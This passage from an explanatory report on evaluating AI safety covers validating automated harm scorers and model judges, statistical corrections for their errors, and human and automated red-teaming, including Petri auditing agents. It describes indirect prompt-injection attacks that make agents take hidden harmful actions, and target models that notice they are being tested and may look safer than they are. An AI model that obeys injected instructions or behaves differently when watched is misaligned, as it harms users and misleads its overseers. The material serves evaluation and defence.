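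High overall agreement can hide many more misses than this. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red team members labelled 600 attempted attacks by hand. The researchers drew 400 of these in roughly equal numbers from attempts that their automated scorer had scored as successes and as failures. Whenever the scorer and the labels disagreed, people relabelled the response without knowing the earlier result. The scorer agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of the attempts but missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

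Once the evaluators are satisfied with the judge, they freeze it. They record the exact model, instructions, settings and cutoff, and publish these with the requests and error counts. Any later change creates a new version that needs its own check. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, for example, names its judge model and the exact version of the StrongREJECT code.

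Six months later, a new chatbot comes out, and the evaluators check whether the judge still works. They have people grade 50 of the new chatbot's stories that the judge flagged and 50 that it passed. People find 30 of the flagged stories harmful, or 60%, compared with 85% in the original test. They also find ten of the passed stories harmful, or 20%, compared with 3% before. If the new chatbot only wrote fewer harmful stories, the harmful share of flagged stories could fall, but the harmful share of passed stories would not rise, so the judge must be doing worse on this chatbot's writing. The evaluators add the 100 labels to the tuning set, revise the judge and collect another batch of labels to test it.

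### What the test leaves out

Evaluators usually combine raters' labels into a single score before building an automated scorer, which removes minority views. If two of StrongREJECT's five raters give a response the highest score and three give it the lowest, the median is the lowest score, and a scorer that also gives the lowest score is counted as fully correct. Evaluators who keep all the labels can instead build a scorer that predicts what share of raters would object.

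Scorers can also lose context. Lee and colleagues argue that harm in counselling builds up over a conversation and depends on the counsellor's role in it. A long run of reassuring replies could make a client dependent on the chatbot, even though each reply may be harmless on its own. A classifier trained on separate replies cannot detect this kind of harm.

A scorer may also fail on harms that the raters never saw. HarmBench's criterion covers only outputs that are in English or that an English speaker could easily recognise as harmful. Souly and colleagues included only requests that leading models refused, in categories that all five companies they checked had banned. This is sensible for testing attacks, because an attack is unnecessary if the model already answers. But it leaves out harmful requests that models answer without any attack, which may matter more to ordinary users.

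### Why scorers age

A scorer can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because new models write differently and style alone can affect the result. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of the outputs in one dataset raised the share of harmful outputs a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to test HarmBench's classifier and three other scorers on attacks against newer models. The researchers did some of the labelling themselves and hired other raters, who first had to pass a ten-example quiz. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, so random guessing would be right half the time. When the only attack was repeating plain requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on those from a larger Gemma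 model.

The lower figure is not comparable with the earlier 93%, because the researchers saved money by labelling only outputs that a StrongREJECT scorer had already flagged as harmful. That scorer had therefore misclassified every harmless output in the sample, and the sample excluded the plain refusals that any scorer classifies correctly. The study is good evidence that these scorers handle difficult cases badly, but weaker evidence about how far they have declined since 2024.

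Language also changes after a judge is trained. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English prompts that use slang or refer to events from after July 2024, which is close to the training cutoff of many of the judges. Explaining the new terms in the judge's instructions raised the average F1 score by 0.06, and irrelevant explanations did little harm. A short glossary may therefore be enough to update a judge on new vocabulary. In a second dataset, of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations gave no consistent benefit, probably because the judges already knew most of the terms.

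Answer keys also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that old answer keys in tests of factual accuracy often marked correct, up-to-date answers as wrong. A misinformation test that asks who leads a country has the same problem after an election changes the leader.

Judges have more trouble with new rules than with new words. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges altered definitions of what counts as unsafe, and found the judges mostly kept applying the boundaries they had learned in training. A developer that changes its policy therefore can't assume rewriting the judge's instructions will change the scores. It also needs outputs that people have labelled under the new policy.

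The scorer's own components can also change. Some toxicity classifiers work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model produces to represent a text. According to *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a small update to the embedding model can break the classifier without any visible sign. The paper recommends retraining the classifier after every such update and warns against relying on its confidence scores to reveal a failure.

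Evaluators therefore need fresh labels when they change the policy or the judge, or when they test a model with a new writing style, a new language or a new type of attack. They also need them before an important decision that depends on a small difference in scores. Fresh labels do not help if the test is contaminated or saturated, two reasons Anthropic gives for evaluations becoming obsolete.

### Whether models can replace the human labels

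Models already do most of the labelling. GPT-4 labelled the training data for HarmBench's classifier, and a model judge labelled all 15,000 responses used to train StrongREJECT's smaller scorer. That scorer was nearly as accurate as the judge, and its ranking of the attacks was slightly closer to the human ranking than the judge's was. In *IndicSafe*, the model judge agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. Given these results, a developer might reasonably question whether human labels are worth paying for.

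But each of these evaluations relied on human labels. Mazeika and colleagues tuned GPT-4 on 600 of them. We only know that StrongREJECT's scorers work because five people scored 1,361 responses, and Bloom's developers labelled outputs by hand to check its scores. These studies show that a small set of human labels can support a much larger set of machine labels, but not that the human labels are unnecessary.

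Checking one judge against several others may miss errors, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some harmful requests on which nearly all the judges agreed with each other but disagreed with people. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on outputs that all the others had got wrong. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, its accuracy would have stayed about the same.

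Another reason to keep people involved is that judge models tend not to follow new definitions of harm. If a judge applies the definition it learned in training regardless of its instructions, a test built entirely from its labels measures whether outputs meet the standards of the company that trained the judge. This may be acceptable for obvious cases, such as instructions for a violent crime, where most people and policies agree, but it is a poor way to find out whether a response insults a religious minority or suits a country with different alcohol laws.

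Checking a scorer takes fairly few human labels. If the scorer finds 90% of harmful outputs, a sample of 100 harmful outputs is enough to estimate that share to within about 6 percentage points, and 400 to within about 3. Finding the harmful outputs can take the most work. If only 2% of a chatbot's responses are harmful, people would have to read about 5,000 random responses to find 100 harmful ones.

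## Errors of automated scorers and how to correct them

An automated scorer can miss a harmful output or flag a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it does not flag. The judge in the Millbrook example had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of about 96%.

Evaluators need to know both sensitivity and specificity, because a program that flagged everything would have a sensitivity of 100% and one that flagged nothing would have a specificity of 100%. With both figures, evaluators can also estimate how much the scorer's errors have distorted a reported rate of harm.

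### Eight scorers on the same outputs

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a scorer counts as successful. Classifiers scored the attempts in 39 papers, model judges in 35, phrase matching in 14 and people in 13, often in combination. Few of the papers defined harm themselves, so the choice of scorer often determined what counted as a success.

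To find out how much that choice matters, the researchers ran eight scorers from these papers on the same outputs. They put the 520 AdvBench requests to two Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using two attacks. The first author then labelled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack without seeing the scorers' results, and found 48 harmful.

The table compares the scorers' outputs with those labels. Llama Guard 3 is Meta's safety classifier. The last four rows show GPT-4o with four different prompts, two of which state criteria for harm.

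| Scorer | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 85% | 97.3% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 98.0% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 99.4% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 95.5% | 0.21 |
| Judge, rating scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 98.4% | 0.65 |
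| Judge, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 79% | 98.8% | 0.76 |
| Judge, rating scale, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 85% | 97.6% | 0.71 |
| Judge, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 81% | 99.2% | 0.81 |

Every scorer agreed with the human labels on more than 92% of the responses, but so few responses were harmful that a program that flagged nothing would have agreed on 95.4%. OpenAI Moderation agreed on less than that, at 92.3%. All eight scorers passed the same 918 responses and flagged the same ten. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful responses.

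A scorer can also produce the right rate by luck, because its errors cancel out. The rating-scale judge without criteria missed 16 harmful responses and flagged 16 harmless ones. It flagged 48 responses in total, as many as the human annotator, but a third of them were harmless.

The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the scorer and the model. The two models' rates were close under the human labels, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, and were also within one percentage point of each other under six of the scorers. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9%, because it missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses, 14 of which answered requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews.

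OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5% for the other model. It flagged 34 of Llama 3's harmless responses, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It scores the response without the request, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb. Only the gap under OpenAI Moderation remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a scorer can create a difference between two models, but weaker evidence that two scorers will rank them in opposite orders.

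The scorers agreed on large differences. All eight rated the second attack far more successful than the first, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points.

Some of the disagreements are mistakes, such as the flagged refusals, while others reflect different ideas of harm. When Llama 3 answered a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, but the HarmBench classifier passed it as parody. Wan and colleagues also tried a ninth scorer, a toxicity classifier, but left it out of the comparison. It flagged three responses, none of them harmful, and missed the harmful ones because instructions for a crime can be politely worded.

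The experiment's main weakness is that one person supplied all the human labels. Nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed, so a kappa of 0.81 could be close to the best possible result or well short of it. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a reference point rather than ground truth.

The sensitivity figures are also based on only 48 harmful responses. The 95% Wilson interval is 83% to 98% for Llama Guard 3 and 68% to 90% for the yes-or-no judge with criteria, so the data do not show which is more sensitive. All the requests were in English and came from one dataset, both target models were old, and the prompt for Llama Guard 3 left out its usual list of hazard categories.

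### Judges that disagree about some subjects

Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o for all their model judges. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six models as judges. GPT-4o-mini wrote responses to 356 prompts. Of the prompts, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions such as whether to hire someone. The other 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe and whether it gave warnings.

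For the violent and criminal prompts in English, the judges agreed about safety 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60. For advice and decisions they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, which is no better than chance. Part of this disagreement was about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by labelling most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it.

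Verdicts could also change when only the language changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one answer safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because the Hindi version lacked warnings, although the English version lacked them too. This judge was generally better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out.

The violent prompts were probably easier to judge because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused them or gave standard disclaimers. The study had no human labels, so it shows that the judges disagree but not which of them are right. It suggests that a majority vote among several judges won't solve the problem for financial advice, since the result would depend on which models voted.

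### Judges swayed by their examples

Evaluators often include a few worked examples in a judge's prompt, and the mix of verdicts in those examples can shift the judge's own verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, decide whether answers to questions about videos were correct. They varied only the four examples in the prompt.

In one set of 200 answers, human annotators accepted 56.5%. The judge accepted 58% when one of its four examples had the verdict "yes", and 86% when three did. Its sensitivity to correct answers rose from 73% to 94%, but its specificity fell from 62% to 24%. On a second dataset, mostly "yes" examples raised the judge's acceptance rate to 83%, compared with 63.5% for the human annotators. Mostly "no" examples produced no matching drop on either dataset.

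Ahmad and colleagues tested only one set of four examples that leaned towards "yes", and that set also had a different mix of question types. Tests with a single example gave results in the same direction, which makes the question types a less likely explanation. The task was unrelated to harm, and a larger model might be more consistent.

A harm judge given mostly harmful examples could report more harm even when the target model hasn't changed. Evaluators can easily correct for this by using equal numbers of examples for each verdict and averaging the results over several sets of examples.

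### How well judges agree with people

Validation studies from 2026 differ widely on how far evaluators can trust model judges. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that the judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. Its kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.67 when the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" in place of "unsafe". Ahmad and colleagues found that the judge's kappa was only 0.17 to 0.36, compared with about 0.69 between the two annotators.

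*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful content in the reasoning that models write before they answer, reports that its automated judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. The study compared the average of two judges' scores on 20 safety principles with the scores of three annotators. The 1,600 scores compared came from only 80 samples, and the 20 scores for the same sample are not independent evidence.

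Most outputs in that study also had low severity scores. If the same was true of the 80 samples, much of the exact agreement could have come from outputs that everyone gave the lowest score.

Studies also use different cutoffs for harm, which makes these comparisons harder. MHSafeEval, the test of AI counsellors by Lee and colleagues, rates harm from 1 to 5 and counts a 2 as a failure. *Chain of Risk* also uses a scale from 1 to 5 but counts only scores of 4 or more as severe. *IndicSafeEval*, a test of models in Indian languages by Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), likewise counts ratings of 4 and 5. A judge's accuracy can also depend on the cutoff. When Wan and colleagues counted only the highest rating as harmful, instead of every rating of 3 or more, the judge's kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.31.

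These results do not establish a general accuracy figure for model judges, so evaluators have to measure sensitivity and specificity at the cutoff they plan to use, on outputs like the ones they plan to score.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses are harmful, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,900 harmless responses, which is 297. In total it flags 387 responses, or 3.87%, which is almost four times the true rate. More than three quarters of the flags are false alarms.

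The same reasoning works for any scorer:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 0.01, the correct rate of 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

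Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for model judges and point out that the uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. The judge in the example overstates true rates below about 23% and understates higher ones. If half of the responses were harmful, it would flag only 46.5% of all responses.

False alarms can also make differences between models look smaller. If one chatbot's true rate of harmful responses is 1% and another's is 2%, the judge flags 3.87% and 4.74%, so a doubling of the true rate looks like an increase of only about a fifth.

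The correction requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, because a scorer with a sum of exactly 1 does no better than chance. The correction can give a negative rate when the flagged rate happens to be low, and evaluators then report zero.

### How many labels the correction needs

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have scored. Suppose the set contains 500 harmless responses and the judge passes 485 of them, for an estimated specificity of 97%. The standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 500), or about 0.0076, which gives a 95% margin of error of ±1.5 points.

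The correction then divides by 0.87, which enlarges this margin. The corrected rate is 1% with a margin of about ±1.7 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.7%. Even this range assumes that the evaluators know the sensitivity and the flagged rate exactly.

Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes all three sources of uncertainty:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

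Here p is the flagged rate among n test responses and θ is the corrected rate. The judge's specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ harmless responses, and its sensitivity q₁ from m₁ harmful ones. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Running the judge on more responses reduces only the first term of the variance, so it cannot make up for a small calibration set.

When harm is rare, θ² is tiny, so errors in the estimated sensitivity hardly matter. In the example, estimating the sensitivity from 100 harmful responses would contribute a margin of less than 0.1 points. Nearly all the labels should therefore go to harmless responses, which are easy to find. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 5,800 of them. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten responses of each kind, then using the rough error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

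They tested the method in simulations with 1,000 test responses, 200 calibration labels and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Their 95% intervals, which include small adjustments for sample size, contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

### Prediction-powered inference

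Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a human-labelled sample to correct the judge's flagged rate. Evaluators subtract the human flagged rate on that sample from the judge's rate on the same sample, then subtract the difference from the judge's rate on the full set. They don't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose the judge flags 3.87% of 100,000 responses. People then label a random sample of 500 and find five harmful, or 1%. The judge flags 20 of the same 500, or 4%. The judge's rate is 3 percentage points too high on the sample, so subtracting 3 points from 3.87% gives an estimate of 0.87% for the full set.

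A later version, called PPI++, gives the judge's results an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the full set − flagged rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 gives the human rate. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. For this judge it is about 0.23, which gives an estimate of 1% + 0.23 × (3.87% − 4%), or 0.97%.

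Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and proved that, in large samples, even the original version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, the version with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be.

They also tested the methods on users' votes between pairs of chatbots, using only 10% of the 414 to 494 votes as calibration labels. The judges were poor, and one had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.44. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction had an average width of 0.76 to 0.96, which makes those intervals almost useless. The PPI++ intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30.

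### When a judge improves on human labels alone

Evaluators could also ignore the judge and report the share of harmful responses in a random labelled sample. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for 500 random human labels, calculated from the formulas of Chen and colleagues. The calculation is for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 that has scored a very large number of other responses.

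| Method | Margin at a true rate of 1% | Margin at a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.9 points | ±4.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.5 points | ±2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±0.8 points | ±1.9 points |

At a true rate of 1%, two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than ignoring the judge, because its false alarms add noise. With the best weight, the judge makes 500 labels as informative as about 625. At a true rate of 30%, the same judge makes them as informative as almost 2,200. The margins of error for the 1% rate are especially rough, since a random sample of 500 would contain only about five harmful responses.

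Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone, assuming evaluators can run the judge on as many responses as they like. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the judge to help, and at that level it helps only when about half of the responses are harmful. At 90%, it helps when between 17% and 83% of responses are harmful. When only 1% are harmful, both must be slightly above 99%.

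Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on chatbot preferences. All fell short of the required accuracy, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

PPI++ has no such threshold, because λ, the weight it gives the judge's scores, can fall to zero when the judge is useless. If the sample is large enough to choose λ well, PPI++ should be at least as precise as human labels alone.

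The gain can be worthwhile even with very few human labels. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) combined 30 human-labelled search queries with a judge's verdicts on 60,000 others. This reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would have achieved without the judge. Using only 3,000 judged queries worked nearly as well, so beyond that point more human labels would have helped more than extra verdicts from the judge.

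### When the calibration data differ from the test data

The two methods rely on different assumptions about the calibration set. Suppose evaluators label a set of red-team responses and find that 30% are harmful. The example judge flags 29.1% of them, which is 0.9 points too low. The evaluators then use the judge on ordinary conversations, where 1% of responses are harmful and the judge flags 3.87%. The original form of prediction-powered inference adds the missing 0.9 points and gives 4.8%. PPI++, with the weight that was best for the red-team set, gives 7.7%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true rate of 1%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets.

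Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. In their simulations, it was the only method that remained unbiased when the calibration set had a different true rate from the test set. Chen and colleagues assume that people label a random sample of the responses under study, and they leave shifts between datasets to future work. Divekar also lists such shifts as a limitation.

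But the Rogan–Gladen correction fails if the judge's error rates change. In the results of Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity was 77% on Llama 2 and only 38% on Llama 3, so the average of 56% is too low for one model and too high for the other. Correcting both models' results with the classifier's average error rates would give success rates of 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3. The gap between the models would grow from 2.5 points to 4.5, even though the human labels give Llama 3 a slightly higher success rate.

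A scorer's error rates may also differ between samples with different rates of harm. Red-team samples can contain many refusals that mention weapons, and a classifier such as OpenAI Moderation may flag these by mistake. Ordinary conversations probably contain fewer such refusals, so specificity measured on red-team responses could underestimate specificity in ordinary use.

The choice of method therefore depends on where the labels come from. If evaluators can label a random sample of the responses they are measuring, PPI++ is more precise. If they have to reuse older labels and have good reason to think that only the rate of harm has changed, the Rogan–Gladen correction is safer. If the judge's error rates may have changed too, both methods require new labels.

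## Adversarial testing by people and by models

Adversarial testers, whether people or models, use the target model's responses to adjust their next attempt. The findings depend on the choice of testers, their instructions and how long they have.

### Running a human exercise

Two large exercises illustrate the steps. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early one, in which Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into harmful replies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants tried to take control of AI agents by placing instructions in material the agents would read, such as an email or a web page.

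Organisers start with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and do. In the competition, the attacker controlled part of one email, file or web page and wanted the agent to take a harmful action without revealing it in the final reply to the user. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point, which a real attacker usually can't do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single attempt, though more skilled attackers might do better.

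The brief sets the testers' goal. Ganguli and colleagues asked their testers to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested some topics, but chose not to define harm. Each tester wrote down a plan before starting and kept to one topic per conversation. The competition's brief was much narrower, with 41 scenarios that each had a specific harmful action, such as marking an important email as read so that the user would miss a deadline. A narrow brief makes success easier to check, but testers who follow it won't report a harm that the organisers didn't think of.

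Organisers then recruit testers. Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. It warned them about disturbing content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 participants.

Testers also need access to the target models, and organisers usually hide which model is which so that nobody concentrates on a famous one. Anthropic assigned models at random. Competition participants chose from a list of anonymous names, shuffled for each person. When a model joins can also affect its results. In an earlier competition on the same platform, in March and April 2025, OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have inflated attackers' success rate against it, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). By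 then, participants had probably practised on the other models.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks.

During the exercise, organisers record every attempt, including the failures, because they need both to calculate a success rate. Anthropic's testers saw two replies at each turn and picked the more harmful one. This gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad reply and gave Anthropic pairs of replies for training a scorer. In the competition, participants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit it for judging only when they thought it had worked. The organisers deleted exact duplicates.

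Anthropic's testers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the scorer rated the chatbot's replies. Three reviewers also rated each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original tester was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. In the competition, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model judge checked the final reply for signs of the attack. Most scenarios used both checks.

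The final report should cover these choices as well as the results. Organisers must also decide how much to publish, since a list of successful attacks is useful to attackers. Ganguli and colleagues released their dataset after removing possible personal information. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment and 95 attacks that worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to government institutes in Britain and the United States.

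### What the testers found

Anthropic's crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on four types of model, each in three sizes. The largest size had 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Model type | Safety measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | No clear change with size |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | About as easy to attack as the plain model |
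| Rejection sampling | The model writes 16 replies, and the scorer picks the two least harmful | Hardest to attack overall, often because the replies were evasive |
| Reinforcement learning | Training rewards replies that the scorer rates well | Harder to attack as size increased, according to the scorer |

The result for the prompted model surprised the researchers, because the same prompt had made models less toxic on a fixed set of questions. They suggest that the fixed questions were less adversarial than conversations with determined people. If so, the fixed test made a weak safety measure look effective.

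The result for reinforcement learning is less secure because Anthropic had trained these models to get good ratings from the scorer and then used the same scorer to measure their harmlessness. Larger models might have become better at getting good ratings without becoming more harmless. The testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size.

Testers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. About 50 people produced 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid testers by the task, so some filled in the blanks of a single template again and again. The main results held when the researchers adjusted for unusually prolific and unusually skilled testers.

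The crowd workers also missed some types of attack. None of them tried to obtain harmful code, although the models had been trained on Python programs. Anthropic's own staff found types of attack that don't appear in the dataset. Reviewers often labeled an attack "Other" because it fit none of the named categories of harm.

The competition's participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against each of the 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such rates are hard to compare, as the next section explains. One difficulty here is that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out its reasoning before acting, while the organisers had switched this off for most of the other models.

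Participants produced successful attacks at a steady pace throughout the competition, so they had not run out when it ended. But many of the 8,648 successes could be variations on the same idea rather than attacks on new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact copies.

### The automated loop

An automated exercise replaces the testers with an attacker model and repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model proposes a batch of attempts.
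2. The target model answers them.
3. An automated scorer grades the answers.
4. The grades shape the next batch, because the attacker model either sees its best attempts as examples or trains on them.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used this approach to make a DeepMind chatbot give offensive replies. The attacker was based on the same language model as the chatbot, and the researchers trained a smaller model on human-labelled conversations to score the replies. They first had the attacker write 500,000 questions without any feedback, and 3.7% of them, more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply.

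They then trained the attacker through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for replies that the scorer rated more offensive. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it mostly repeated one kind of question, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

A reward for success alone encourages this. Once an attacker has an approach that works 40% of the time, anything unfamiliar will probably earn less. Perez and colleagues counteracted the problem with a penalty for moving too far from the way the attacker wrote before this training. The attacker learns by minimising:

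training loss = α × drift penalty + (1 − α) × attack loss

The attack loss falls as the replies become more offensive, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The repetitive attacker had an α of 0.3. An attacker with an α of 0.4 wrote questions that were about as varied and as effective as a set written by paid human testers.

Other designs can reward variety directly. Suppose each attempt is graded from 0 to 1, and the loop subtracts half of the attempt's similarity to earlier ones. A near-copy with a grade of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.425. A fresh attempt with a grade of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.55, so the loop favours it.

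Differently worded attempts can still expose the same weakness. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore also requires coverage, the share of harm categories in which the loop has found at least one failure. A loop that finds hundreds of failures in one of six categories and none in the others has a coverage of 17%.

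### How a loop exploits its scorer

A loop favours whatever its scorer flags, even if the scorer is wrong. The judge in the previous section flagged 387 of 10,000 responses, 297 of them harmless. If an attacker model used those 387 cases as examples, it would mostly learn to trigger false alarms. The reported success rate could then climb with each round while the target model did no more harm than before. For example, a loop guided by OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flagged refusals that mentioned weapons, could reach a high success rate by asking about weapons and collecting refusals.

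Missed harms also distort the search. If a scorer misses a kind of harmful output, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and shifts to other kinds. The HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, so a search that relied on it would tend to neglect misinformation. The resulting report might then suggest that the target model resists such requests.

Perez and colleagues warn about both kinds of error. They suggest having other classifiers or people confirm the flagged cases, and lowering the scorer's cutoff to catch more harm, though this also raises more false alarms. Evaluators can also avoid using the final scorer to develop attacks, as HarmBench's developers did by using a second classifier, but some exploits will still work on the final scorer if the two share errors.

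### Auditing agents

Many early automated testing loops produced single questions. Auditing agents, which became common in 2025, hold long conversations with the target model and invent the setting it works in.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a widely used example of adversarial testing by models. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test, such as an AI assistant discovering a mistake in its own work. A language model called the auditor then plays the user, makes up documents and simulates the results of any tools the target model calls. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 scales, including deception of the user and cooperation with misuse, and researchers read the transcripts that look most worrying.

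In the first published results, five models served as auditor and judge in all 25 combinations, testing 14 target models on 111 seed instructions. Using several judges helps reveal favouritism, and Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. Comparisons between models are more informative than absolute scores. Anthropic advises against reading much into the absolute scores because many seed instructions aren't designed to provoke the behaviour that a given scale measures.

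Early versions of the auditors asked leading questions, created obviously artificial situations, gave up after one refusal, or badgered the target into behaviour that matters only if it is spontaneous. Anthropic also found that models were not very good at devising strategies, and it recommends giving them detailed instructions.

An artificial situation can alert the target model that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and returns any that seem implausible for rewriting. With this classifier and improved seed instructions, the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested fell by a median of 47.3% in relative terms. However, the more realistic settings also made opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some target models apparently missed them, which may make those models look better behaved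 than they are.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AISI uses it too. The latest version of Petri can run the target model with the software and instructions it would have in real use. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as independent of any AI company.

### How much auditing agents miss

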